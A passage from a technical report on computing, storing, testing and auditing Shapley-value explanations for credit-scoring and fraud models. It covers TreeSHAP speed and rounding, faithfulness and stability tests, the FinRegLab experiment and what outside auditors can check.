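| SHAP package | Payments × references | 10 days (estimated) |
| GPUTreeShap, on a graphics processor | Payments × references | 14 hours (estimated) |
| PLTreeShap | Payments + references | 245 seconds |
| WOODELF | Payments + references | 12 seconds |

WOODELF, their own method, groups records by pattern instead of comparing each payment with each reference. For a leaf reached after six questions, a record has one of at most 64 patterns, depending on which of its answers follow the path to that leaf. The program counts the references with each pattern, calculates the attributions once for each pattern a payment could have, and looks up the result for each payment.

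Deep trees have too many patterns for this method. At each question, the payment, the reference or both can stay on the path. If neither does, the leaf contributes nothing. The three remaining cases give 3^D combinations at depth D, or 729 at depth 6 and more than 500,000 at depth 12. In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) found a regularity in the table of combinations that reduces the growth to 2^D. For a depth-12 model on the same fraud data, this cut the time from 58 minutes to 104 seconds.

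The gain is much smaller for a lender with few references. The SHAP package's running time is roughly proportional to the number of references, so with 100 it falls from an estimated 10 days to about 12 minutes. A lender with six groups may not need a tree algorithm. For a model like FinRegLab's, scoring all 64 mixtures takes up to about 630,000 steps per reference, while the SHAP package's method takes up to about 1.3 million. The two methods would take about the same number of steps with seven groups, and with ten, scoring every mixture would take eight times as many as the package's method. Scoring the mixtures also gives group attributions directly, whereas the values for individual inputs do not always add up to them.

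Nadel and Wettenstein also report that the SHAP package uses only the first 100 records of a larger reference set. A lender that supplied 1,000 approved applicants, sorted from oldest to newest application, would compare refusals with only the oldest 100. The choice of reference records can change the leading reason for a refusal, so a validator should check which records the software used.

### Graphics processors and rounding errors

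A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of simple calculations at once. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) splits TreeSHAP's work by path and record so that it can run this way. With a medium-sized model of 100 trees, eight GPUs explained 1.2 million records a second, compared with about 7,000 for 40 ordinary processor cores. For batches of fewer than about 180 records, the ordinary cores finished sooner because a GPU takes time to start. GPUs are therefore much better suited to overnight runs than to explaining one application at a time.

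A newer method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, calculates the same path-dependent values with a different formula. Suppose each of the other inputs is included with probability p, and consider the average effect of adding utilization. Utilization's Shapley value is the average of that effect as p runs from 0 to 1. In the toy score, with a reference applicant who has no marks, the effect is 0.9 + 0.8p, because the interaction counts only if the late payment is included. Its average is 1.3, as before. For a real tree, the program calculates the effect at eight fixed values of p and takes a weighted average, which is accurate to the limit of standard computer arithmetic.

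In tests by Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, the method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. For a model with 1,000 deep trees trained on census data, the time to explain 1,000 records fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. XGBoost's developers have merged the method into their program, so lenders that use XGBoost can get the speedup by updating their software.

A validator who wants to see interactions, such as the 0.8 in the toy score, also needs a value for each pair of inputs. TreeSHAP took about 33 seconds to calculate these values for 100 census records, roughly 40 times as long per record as ordinary attributions. The new method took 2.4 seconds. A lender can limit the computing time by calculating pair values for only a sample of applicants.

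Fast exact methods can still give wrong answers because of rounding. On trees more than 32 questions deep, TreeSHAP's attributions stopped adding up to the score. Lenders usually use much shallower trees, but LightGBM sets no depth limit by default. Linear TreeSHAP needs fewer steps than TreeSHAP but is numerically unstable, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that an earlier version was even less stable.

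*QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares TreeSHAP with the faster Linear TreeSHAP on five text-classification models with trees up to 100 questions deep. TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per record, and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87. The benchmark counts a result as broken if the attributions fail to add up to the score within 0.0001. A lender can run this check on every explanation with very little computation. It catches rounding errors, but it can't detect when the total is correct but wrongly divided among the inputs.

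### Explainers that learn to predict attributions

All of these methods start over with each applicant or each model. A learned explainer is a second model, usually a neural network, trained to predict the attributions from the applicant's record. Training it takes many evaluations of the credit model, but each new explanation takes only a single pass through the network. Musco and Witter mention this approach as a way to reuse what the lender has learned from one applicant to explain another.

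There is little reason to accept the extra error of a learned explainer for boosted trees, since exact attributions already take milliseconds. A learned explainer is more useful for a large neural network, where every evaluation is slow. The lender has to retrain the explainer after changing the credit model, and a low average error doesn't rule out a large error for an unusual applicant. A careful lender would regularly compare the explainer's predictions with a slower, more accurate calculation, including for rare types of application.

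A lender can also train boosted trees to reproduce a neural network's predictions and run TreeSHAP on the trees. The attributions are exact for the trees but may be wrong for the network the lender used to refuse the applicant.

### When exact computation is feasible

How hard it is to compute Shapley values exactly depends on the model, the output being explained and the way missing inputs are filled in. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that, if the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for a linear formula, because the average output is the formula applied to the average inputs. That shortcut doesn't work for the probability from a logistic regression. They also showed that the exact calculation in this case belongs to a class of counting problems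 with no known efficient method. A lender with a scorecard avoids the difficulty by explaining the log odds, which are a plain sum.

For boosted trees, it also matters whether the model outputs a number or a class, such as approve or refuse. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a fixed reference or independent draws, exact attributions can be computed efficiently for the number but not for the class. TreeSHAP can treat leaves separately only because the score is their sum, and this no longer works once the program compares the sum with a cutoff. For neural networks, exact attributions are hard to compute even with one fixed reference.

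The conditional version is harder still. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is intractable with real records, even for decision trees, so no corrected form of TreeSHAP could compute it both efficiently and exactly.

These proofs describe how the work grows with the number of inputs in the worst case. A lender can still compute exact attributions for a small number of input groups. With six groups and a fixed reference, this takes 64 evaluations for any output of any model, including the refusal itself.

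### What a production team measures

Published benchmarks mainly report how long a batch takes. A lender choosing a tool needs to know more:

| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Typical response time | Median time to explain one applicant, including loading the data |
| Worst-case response time | Time for the slowest one in 1,000, at the busiest hour |
| Throughput | Explanations per second in a large batch |
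| Cost per decision | Computing, plus a share of validation and review |
| Approximation error | Difference from exact attributions, and how often the listed reasons change |
| Repeatability | Whether the stored record reproduces the reasons on the notice |
| Model coverage | Which models and outputs the tool can explain, and whether exactly |
| Behavior after retraining | What the lender has to rebuild and check again |

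High throughput doesn't guarantee a fast response. Forty cores working on different records can finish 7,000 records a second even though each record takes several milliseconds. A large batch can also delay an applicant whose record is queued behind it.

An explanation tool may cover fewer kinds of model than its name suggests. For example, DeepSHAP adapts Shapley values to neural networks, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as exact only for linear models and some simple layers with one fixed reference. For more complex networks it is a heuristic, so the lender has to measure its error.

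Computing costs little in the published examples. LinkedIn's run used 1,500 core-hours for 20 million records. At an assumed but plausible price of 5 cents per core-hour, the run would have cost $75, or less than a thousandth of a cent per record. A reviewer paid $40 an hour who spent one minute on each record would cost about 67 cents per record, more than 100,000 times as much.

Nearly all of these speeds come from the people who built the tools, some of whom have worked for companies with an interest in the results. Mitchell works for Nvidia, which makes the GPUs used in the tests, and Yang worked for LinkedIn. Much of the code is public, so a lender can repeat the tests on its own model, and should, because none of the benchmarks were run on a lender's production system, where fetching the applicant's data might take longer than computing the attribution.

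### Payments, loans and overnight runs

A fraud model may have a fraction of a second to block a card payment, but the explanation can usually wait until an analyst opens the case. The bank can therefore produce explanations after the decision, and only for the payments it flags, which greatly reduces the number needed. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, one of whom said that financial crime investigators have to clear cases in one to three days.

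A loan applicant may expect a decision within seconds. With six groups, 100 references and 50 microseconds per evaluation, the attribution takes about a third of a second on one core, so the lender could show the reasons immediately. US law allows 30 days, so the lender could also compute the reasons overnight, but applicants and call-center staff would then have to wait for them.

Explanations for notices, monitoring and validation can be produced overnight. For work not tied to live transactions, one interview participant would be content to start a run in the evening and collect the results the next morning. Another thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour to respond. A lender can meet both needs by using ordinary processors for single applicants and GPUs for large batches.

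Counterfactual explanations can take longer because they require a search. One participant called the search very expensive for a large model. A lender could run it only for applicants who ask what would have changed the decision.

Interviewees generally ranked speed and cost below accuracy and compliance. One reported no major costs from running explanations, while another, who worked at a larger volume, had to limit paid calls to outside software. The sample was small and mostly European, so the interviews illustrate the range of concerns but not how common each one is.

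### Storing an explanation

If an applicant disputes a refusal a year later, the lender has to explain the model that made the decision, which it may have replaced since. Running the old application through the current model could produce different reasons. The lender therefore needs to store:

- the inputs exactly as the model received them
- the versions of the model, the calibration and the cutoff
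- the reference applicants, or a permanent label for that set
- the attribution method, software version and random seed
- the groups, the attributions and the wording of the notice

The attributions take little space. At 8 bytes each, 300 attributions for each of a million applicants a day take up 2.4 gigabytes a day, which is less than a terabyte a year. Storing the reference set once, with a label in each applicant's record, avoids copying 100 files for every refusal.

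*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype that follows part of this approach. The prototype stores the model, data preparation, calibration, explainer and cutoff as separate files, and reloads them to check that they reproduce the same results. The paper also tests whether explanations stay similar over time. Its rankings of inputs by average importance for 2017 and 2018 loans have a correlation of 0.996. But the same model scored both years, so the result doesn't show what would happen after retraining. Stable averages can also hide changes for individual applicants.

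Software updates can also affect repeatability. XGBoost's new attribution method uses the same command as the old one, so two computers running identical code on different versions of XGBoost could produce slightly different numbers. The difference would rarely matter, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied reasons. Keeping the original attributions lets the lender see whether a changed reason comes from a rounding difference or a real error.

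After retraining the model, the lender has to rebuild any precomputed tables and rescore its reference applicants. Some who narrowly passed under the old model may now fail, which would make them poor references for explaining refusals. The lender also has to repeat its tests of the groups and wording, because the new model may use an input differently.

### What reviewers can get through

Researchers have timed the software far more carefully than the people who review its results. The following estimates use invented but plausible times.

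Suppose a validator spends 15 minutes on each input's curve in an additive model and 30 minutes on each interaction between a pair of inputs. A model with 30 inputs and 10 pairs takes 12.5 hours to read. With 300 inputs and the same 10 pairs, it takes 80 hours. If testing and documentation take another 120 hours, a validator who works 1,600 hours a year can review eight of the larger models. If the bank retrains each model every quarter and repeats the full review, the same person can cover only two. The bank could review more models by rereading only the curves that changed, if software can reliably identify them.

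Boosted trees have no curves to read, so the validator reviews test results and samples of explanations. Checking 100,000 notices for one minute each would take slightly more than one person's working year. If 1 percent of notices contain an error, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and reviewing the sample at five minutes per notice takes 25 hours. A random sample could easily miss an error that affects only a few unusual applicants, so the validator should also select some rare cases deliberately.

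Investigators must review alerts one at a time. If each review takes 30 minutes, an investigator can clear about 15 alerts a day, so 1,500 daily alerts require 100 investigators. An explanation that saved five minutes per alert would reduce this to about 83, while displaying the same explanation half a second sooner would barely change the number of investigators needed.

Explanations can also create work. One data scientist whom Evite and colleagues interviewed showed charts of SHAP values to a bank's business team, who could not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. The data scientist had to rewrite the results by hand. Others use language models to put the values into words, but one participant stressed that the output needs constant manual checks. For refusal notices, a fixed list of approved phrases takes less work to review, because staff can check each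 phrase once.

With a readable model, most of this work happens during development. Developers have to choose the bins or inspect the curves, combine overlapping inputs and investigate effects that make no sense. Once the model is in use, explaining a decision takes almost no extra computation. The program has already looked up the applicant's points to calculate the score, so it only has to subtract the reference applicant's points and sort the differences. The lender still has to choose reference applicants and wording, but it has no separate attribution software to validate.

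The saving from using a readable model depends more on how often the lender retrains the model than on how many people apply. Suppose a readable model takes 300 more staff hours to build than boosted trees, and later updates take equally long for both. Suppose also that validating the attribution procedure for boosted trees takes 200 hours at first and 100 hours after each retraining. Total staff hours are then equal after one retraining, and the readable model takes fewer after the second. If these hours are the same for a lender with ten thousand applicants and one with ten million, both would break even after one retraining.

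## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

The law requires reasons that are faithful to the lender's model. A lender also wants them to be stable, meaning that small changes in the applicant's data, the random seed or the training sample barely alter them. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a list of the true reasons to check an explanation against. Researchers instead change some of the applicant's inputs and check whether the score changes in the way the explanation implies. They have proposed many such tests, and different tests can rank the same two explanations differently.

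### Three tests of faithfulness

Infidelity treats an attribution as a set of predictions about how the score will change. If φ is the attribution, s is the score and I is the amount subtracted from each input, then

infidelity = average of [φ · I - (s(x) - s(x - I))]²

The product φ · I is the sum of each input's attribution times the amount subtracted from that input. In the toy score, removing a mark subtracts 1, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed marks' attributions. Lower infidelity means the attributions predict the fall more accurately.

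The table below compares two attributions for the refused applicant. The first uses Shapley values measured against someone with no marks (1.6, 1.3 and 0.5). The second credits each mark with the full effect of removing it alone (2.0, 1.7 and 0.5).

| Marks removed | Actual fall in log odds | Shapley prediction | One-at-a-time prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Utilization | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
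| Young file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late payment, utilization | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Late payment, young file | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Utilization, young file | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| All three | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

If the test removes only one mark at a time, the one-at-a-time attribution has zero infidelity and the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.11. If it gives all seven removals equal weight, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.09 and the one-at-a-time attribution has 0.18. No set of three numbers can be right in every row, because their sums cannot represent the interaction between utilization and the late payment.

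Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a short list of reasons, R, instead of a full attribution:

sufficiency = s(x) - s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) - s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the listed inputs are kept. A small fall suggests that those inputs were enough to produce the score. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the listed inputs are removed, and a large fall suggests that the score depended on them. Both tests were designed for text, where removing an input means deleting a word. A lender has to replace the input with a reference value instead.

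Suppose the toy lender explains the refusal itself, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and lists only the late payment. The lender would have approved the application without the late payment, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible result. But a late payment alone would not have led to a refusal, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible result. The late payment was necessary for this refusal but not sufficient, and the list doesn't distinguish between necessary and sufficient reasons.

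### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Resetting one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, taking the top two inputs of each as its list of reasons:

| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
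|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. Resetting input 1 alone has by far the largest effect, but most of that effect depends on the other inputs, so keeping only inputs 1 and 2 leaves a score of just 1. Adding an input never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't unusual.

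Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but the requirement doesn't specify which claim, so the tests would still disagree if measurement were more precise. The choice of test should be justified by the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose and the purposes it serves. For refusal notices, they think these considerations support using a reference applicant near the cutoff but don't determine how to treat interactions, because splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice but can leave a useful reason off the notice.

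The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure for choosing reasons has been shown to be equivalent to maximizing the result of one faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of inputs and measures the correlation between how far the model's score falls and how many of the listed reasons are in each group. If a bank used both the procedure and this test, no other notice of the same length could get a higher test result. A validator should therefore use a test that the procedure doesn't automatically pass.

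### The FinRegLab experiment

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the main experiment on lending data, which compared commercial and open-source explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess ran the experiment at Stanford with P-R Stark and others at FinRegLab, using credit bureau records for about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while the boosted trees and a larger neural network used all 652. The AUC was 0.820 for the logistic regression and 0.871 for the boosted trees.

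Five companies and the research team then used nine tools to explain the scores of 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10 percent. Each tool had to identify the four inputs most responsible for each applicant's score. Four tools picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, two picked those with the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, and three used LIME.

In the nearest-neighbor test, the researchers looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often would, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved the four inputs in a favorable direction and measured the change in predicted default risk. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random:

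| How the tool chose inputs | Neighbors approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Neighbors approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | -4 points | 9% | -7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | -12 points |
| Random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

For the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values clearly found inputs that mattered, and LIME was little better than chance. The two tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP values fell in between, with 15 to 24 percent of neighbors approved. They ranked inputs by size alone, so if a long credit history lowered an applicant's risk by more than anything else raised it, they would wrongly list the long history as a reason for the refusal. Whether a tool used SHAP or LIME, and whether it took the sign into account, mattered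 more than whether it was commercial or free.

The results for logistic regression are less clear because SHAP did better on the nearest-neighbor test and LIME on the perturbation test. The choice of test therefore affected the ranking of real tools as well as of invented attributions.

Correlated inputs may explain part of this. Suppose a model uses late payments in the past year, but a tool names late payments in the past two years, which the model ignores. Many neighbors who match on the two-year record will also match on the one-year record, so the model will refuse them and the tool will score well. The perturbation test would reveal the mistake, because changing an input the model doesn't use has no effect. But that test changes inputs without changing the others that normally move with them. Even for the best tool, it turned only 15 percent of the complex models' refusals into approvals.

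Blattner and Spiess also asked companies for changes that could get a rejected applicant approved within a year. For the boosted trees, the companies suggested an average of 62 changes per applicant, and these succeeded for 36 percent of applicants. One tool succeeded for 98 percent, but it suggested an average of 235 changes. For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs in the four reasons the same company had given for the refusal.

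The experiment has important limits. The researchers didn't know the true reasons, so they could only compare tools with each other and with chance. They couldn't test the wording of notices because the credit bureau had masked the names of some inputs. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender can't use them to choose a supplier. The companies may have changed their products since 2023, and the later credit studies described below use public datasets and mostly open-source methods.

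### How often methods name different inputs

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about explanations that contradict each other, and 84 percent said they encountered such contradictions in their everyday work.

Blattner and Spiess measured agreement between explanation tools by comparing them in pairs and counting how many of the four inputs each tool named matched. Pairs explaining the same complex model agreed on 0.7 inputs on average. The average was 1.8 when both tools used positive SHAP values and 0.3 when both used LIME. For logistic regression, the average over all pairs was 1.8.

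Some of this disagreement is superficial, because one tool may list 60-day delinquencies where another lists 90-day delinquencies. When the researchers grouped the inputs into 14 types, such as severe delinquency and utilization, agreement between the positive-SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.3. Grouping by loan product raised it to 3.1, but that scheme has only four categories, so tools will often match by chance. The average over all pairs, including the weak tools, was even higher, at 3.5. A lender that groups its inputs should therefore compare agreement with what random choices would produce.

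*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found a similar division between families of methods on the German credit data. Three versions of SHAP gave the same ten most important inputs, and LIME shared six of them. But two of the SHAP versions placed only seven inputs in the same positions. A refusal notice has room for about four reasons, so the order can matter as much as which inputs are in the top ten.

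Agreement between tools is weak evidence of faithfulness, because several tools can share the same mistake. For example, the two tools that ranked SHAP values while ignoring their sign would probably often have agreed with each other.

### What makes explanations unstable

SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, so they can't all stay the same when the score jumps. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses this to show that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. If each SHAP value changes by at most a certain amount between two similar applicants, the score can change by at most the sum of those amounts. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age have opposite signs for people of nearly the same age.

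An explanation can be stable without being faithful. A procedure that gave every applicant the same four reasons, for example, would be perfectly stable. Boosted trees may add a large penalty when utilization passes 80 percent, in which case a faithful explanation for someone at 81 percent has to differ from one for someone at 79 percent. An explanation that hid this difference would be stable but wrong. LIME was the most stable method on the German data, but the LIME tools in the FinRegLab experiment often failed to identify what mattered in complex models.

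Explanations can also be unstable when defaults are rare, because the model has fewer of them to learn from. In a group of 1,000 borrowers with a 20 percent default rate, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.08. With a default rate of 2.3 percent, as in FinRegLab's later data, it is about 0.21. An effect estimated by comparing two groups with the lower rate has a standard error of about 0.30. The gap between the toy applicant's two leading reasons is also 0.30, so a new sample of borrowers could easily reverse their order.

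SMOTE, a common remedy for rare outcomes, can make explanations less stable. It adds artificial examples of the rare outcome to the training data by blending real ones. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tested it on staff records in which 16.1 percent of employees had left. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, SMOTE raised the F1 score from 0.172 to 0.333 but lowered an index of explanation stability from 0.943 to 0.770. The effect varied between datasets and models, and these records are not about credit, so a lender would have to measure the effect on its own data.

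Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the Taiwanese credit card data, changing only the random seed. They avoided resampling because they were concerned that artificial records would distort the SHAP values. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang ranked each model's inputs by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts, and found that how consistently an input ranked was related to its importance.

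They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ - n)]

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of inputs, and S measures how far the inputs' rank totals spread around their average. W covers the whole ranking, so it can miss a change at the top. If two models rank three inputs and disagree only about the order of the top two, W is 0.75. With 79 inputs, the number in Lin and Wang's data after they split up the categories, the same disagreement gives a W of 0.99999. A lender would learn more by counting how many refused applicants get a different leading reason.

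### Different reasons from equally accurate models

Retraining can change an applicant's reasons even if the score stays the same. Suppose the toy lender retrains its model and gets

f = -3.0 + 1.2U + 0.9L + 0.5Y + 0.8UL

The second formula swaps the effects of utilization and a late payment. Both formulas predict about equally well if people with only the utilization mark and people with only the late payment are similar in number and default at about the same rate. The refused applicant scores 0.4 under both formulas, but the Shapley value is now 1.6 for utilization and 1.3 for the late payment, so utilization becomes the leading reason.

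Each explanation is faithful to its own model. The lender has to report the reasons from the model it used, so changing the new notice to match the old one would make it inaccurate. Still, an applicant who reapplied with the same file would get a different explanation and could reasonably wonder whether either was right. Some decisions would also change. Using the old formula, the lender narrowly approves an applicant with high utilization and a short credit history, and refuses one with a late payment and a short credit history. Using the new formula, it does the opposite.

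The FinRegLab experiment shows how large such differences can be. The boosted trees and the larger neural network had similar AUCs, 0.871 and 0.860. But when tools based on positive SHAP values explained the same applicant under both models, only 1.2 of the four named inputs matched on average (30 percent). Between the boosted trees and the logistic regression, 25 percent matched. These models differ more than two versions of the same model would, so the figures do not estimate how much explanations change in routine retraining.

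Grouping inputs probably removes much of the change. If one model relies on 60-day delinquencies and another on 90-day delinquencies, the total for late payments may be nearly the same in both. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, which grouped the inputs, switching to another boosted-tree program rarely changed the leading reason. Grouping would not help the toy lender, because utilization and late payments are separate reasons.

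Before replacing a model, a lender could explain the same sample of refused applications with the old and new versions and count how many leading reasons change. It could also compare several candidate models with nearly equal accuracy this way and prefer one whose reasons its validators find easier to defend. That choice also affects which applicants the lender approves, so the validators should see the changes in both approvals and reasons.

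### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some attributions can be useless for predicting how an applicant's score changes when an input changes. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

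The theorem assumes that the input can take many values, including some reference values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The argument works roughly as follows, using an applicant with 80 percent utilization and a reference applicant with 30 percent:

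1. Take a model that uses only utilization. It gives a score of 0 at 30 percent and 1 at 80 percent, and the score rises steadily between 70 and 90 percent.
2. Take a second model with the same scores at 30 and 80 percent, but whose score falls between 70 and 90 percent. It can do this by rising above 1 before it reaches 70 percent.
3. Each method must give utilization an attribution of 1 in both models, because the attribution has to equal the gap.
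4. Paying the card down slightly lowers the estimated risk in the first model and raises it in the second. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model the lender has.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any attribution and any two kinds of local behavior, so in the worst case no rule based only on the attribution can beat random guessing. Their theorem covers model families that include piecewise-linear models. Boosted trees change in steps instead, but the same example works with steps.

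A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also tested trained neural networks. On five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, they checked whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient, which is the slope of the score at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better.

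This result can be reconciled with the FinRegLab experiment, in which SHAP did well and LIME did badly, because the two studies concern different tasks. Blattner and Spiess had the tools pick four inputs out of hundreds, and a tool can beat chance at that by avoiding inputs that hardly matter. Bilodeau and colleagues examined what a limited change to each input would do. An attribution can therefore be good enough to choose the reasons for a notice but still be a poor guide to the effect of paying down a credit card balance by 10 percent.

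A lender can answer one of these questions without any attribution by using a monotone constraint. If estimated risk can never fall as utilization rises, the second model in the example is impossible. However, the score could still be flat between 70 and 90 percent utilization. Utilization would then have an attribution of 1, even though paying the card down from 80 to 72 percent would not change the score.

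### What remains possible

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where all the common methods correctly describe the effect of a change. The gradient is reliable for very small changes in a smooth model. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered records. They proved that if the score can't change too abruptly, random trials will eventually reveal whether it responds to an input. For example, if a tenth of the possible changes would produce a noticeable response, 22 trials have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those changes.

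The number of trials grows quickly when several inputs can change together. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms, which would take one second at 50 microseconds per evaluation. With boosted trees, a lender can determine exactly whether the score is sensitive to a single input. The score changes only at the thresholds in the trees, so scoring the applicant once between each pair of neighboring thresholds covers every possible value.

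Another response is to attribute the score to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to groups can succeed. In the toy case, grouping utilization with the late payment attributes 2.9 to the pair and 0.5 to the young file. These two numbers correctly predict the fall in log odds if the lender resets the pair, the young file or both, but they can't predict the change if the applicant only pays down the card.

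*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows that SHAP values become informative about a model when they are guaranteed to change little between similar applicants. A lender would usually have to establish that guarantee itself, since ordinary training doesn't provide one. Even then, a chart of SHAP values can mislead if the model isn't additive.

Defenders of attributions can reply that much of the disagreement comes from asking a vague question. "Why was this application refused?" doesn't specify whom to compare the applicant with, which output to explain or which inputs to group together. A lender could instead ask which groups of inputs account for the difference in log odds between this applicant and a specified set of people who narrowly passed. Two correct programs that calculate exact Shapley values for that question must give the same answer.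 Using the same comparison set each time also removes variation between runs caused by drawing different background samples.

The reply is convincing about differences between programs, but it doesn't show that the lender chose the right references or that Shapley values are the right way to divide an interaction. The choice of how to divide the interaction matters in Shanklin and colleagues' four-input example, but not in the toy case, where the late payment comes first whether it gets all, half or none of the extra 0.8, provided that utilization is treated in the same way.

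A lender with six groups can find out which of its notices depend on the choice of test without running the model again. To calculate the Shapley values, it has already scored all 64 mixtures of the applicant's record and each reference record, and those scores are enough to work out the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of every possible list of reasons. The choice matters only when the two tests favor different lists for an applicant. In those cases, a reviewer can look at the interaction responsible before the lender sends the notice.

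## What an outside auditor can verify

Most tests of an explanation involve running the lender's model on altered applications. The lender can do this at any time, but applicants can't, and an outside auditor needs the lender's cooperation. An auditor can work out an entire scorecard from a few hundred test applications, but may have to test claims about boosted trees one at a time, even with full access to the model.

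### The lender's conflict of interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. A developer looking for mistakes in a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a lender explaining a refusal may not want to give one, because the applicant could use it to challenge the decision. Yet the lender chooses the attribution method, its settings, the reference applicants and the model itself.

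A lender could steer its explanations through a series of these choices, each of which looks reasonable. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. They also found that, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from boosted trees worked for a logistic regression trained on the same data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions but could give quite different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. Researchers have also shown that explanations can conceal what a model relies on.

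The applicant can't contest these choices. Suppose the toy lender compares the refused applicant with other late payers and lists utilization first. An equally correct calculation would put the late payment first, but the applicant doesn't know which reference the lender used and can't run the model. Bordt and colleagues add that people come to trust an expert's explanations by testing them repeatedly, whereas an applicant may deal with a lender only once.

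The conflict is limited because US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and a lender may want a refused applicant to return with a better credit file. A regulator could also set the method and the reference in advance, but someone would then have to check that lenders followed the rule.

### Four levels of access

The table shows what an auditor can check about each kind of model. Each level includes the ones above it.

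| Access | Scorecard | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Whether a characteristic always costs the same points, if letters give points | Whether reported effects fit on one curve, if letters give their sizes | Only obvious contradictions |
| Queries that return scores | The whole calculation | The whole calculation, with many more queries | The effect of particular changes |
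| Full model | Every line, by reading it | Every curve and pair, by reading them | Any applicant's score and attributions, by computing them |
| Model, training data and records | How developers chose the bins and points | Whether an odd curve reflects past lending practices | Whether retraining changes approvals and reasons |

A consumer group that has only the letters sent to refused applicants could check a scorecard's explanations if the letters listed the points for each factor. On the toy scorecard, a recent late payment lowers every applicant's score by 35 points, so if one letter lists 35 and another lists 20, measured against the same reference, the lender has misdescribed its model. A similar check works for an additive model without pairwise interactions, because utilization must contribute the same amount for any two applicants with the same utilization. With boosted trees, the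 numbers can differ even when both letters are accurate. Measured against someone with no marks, a late payment has a Shapley value of 1.2 for an applicant with no other marks and 1.6 for one who also has high utilization. US notices don't have to include such numbers, so the group usually couldn't run this check on any model.

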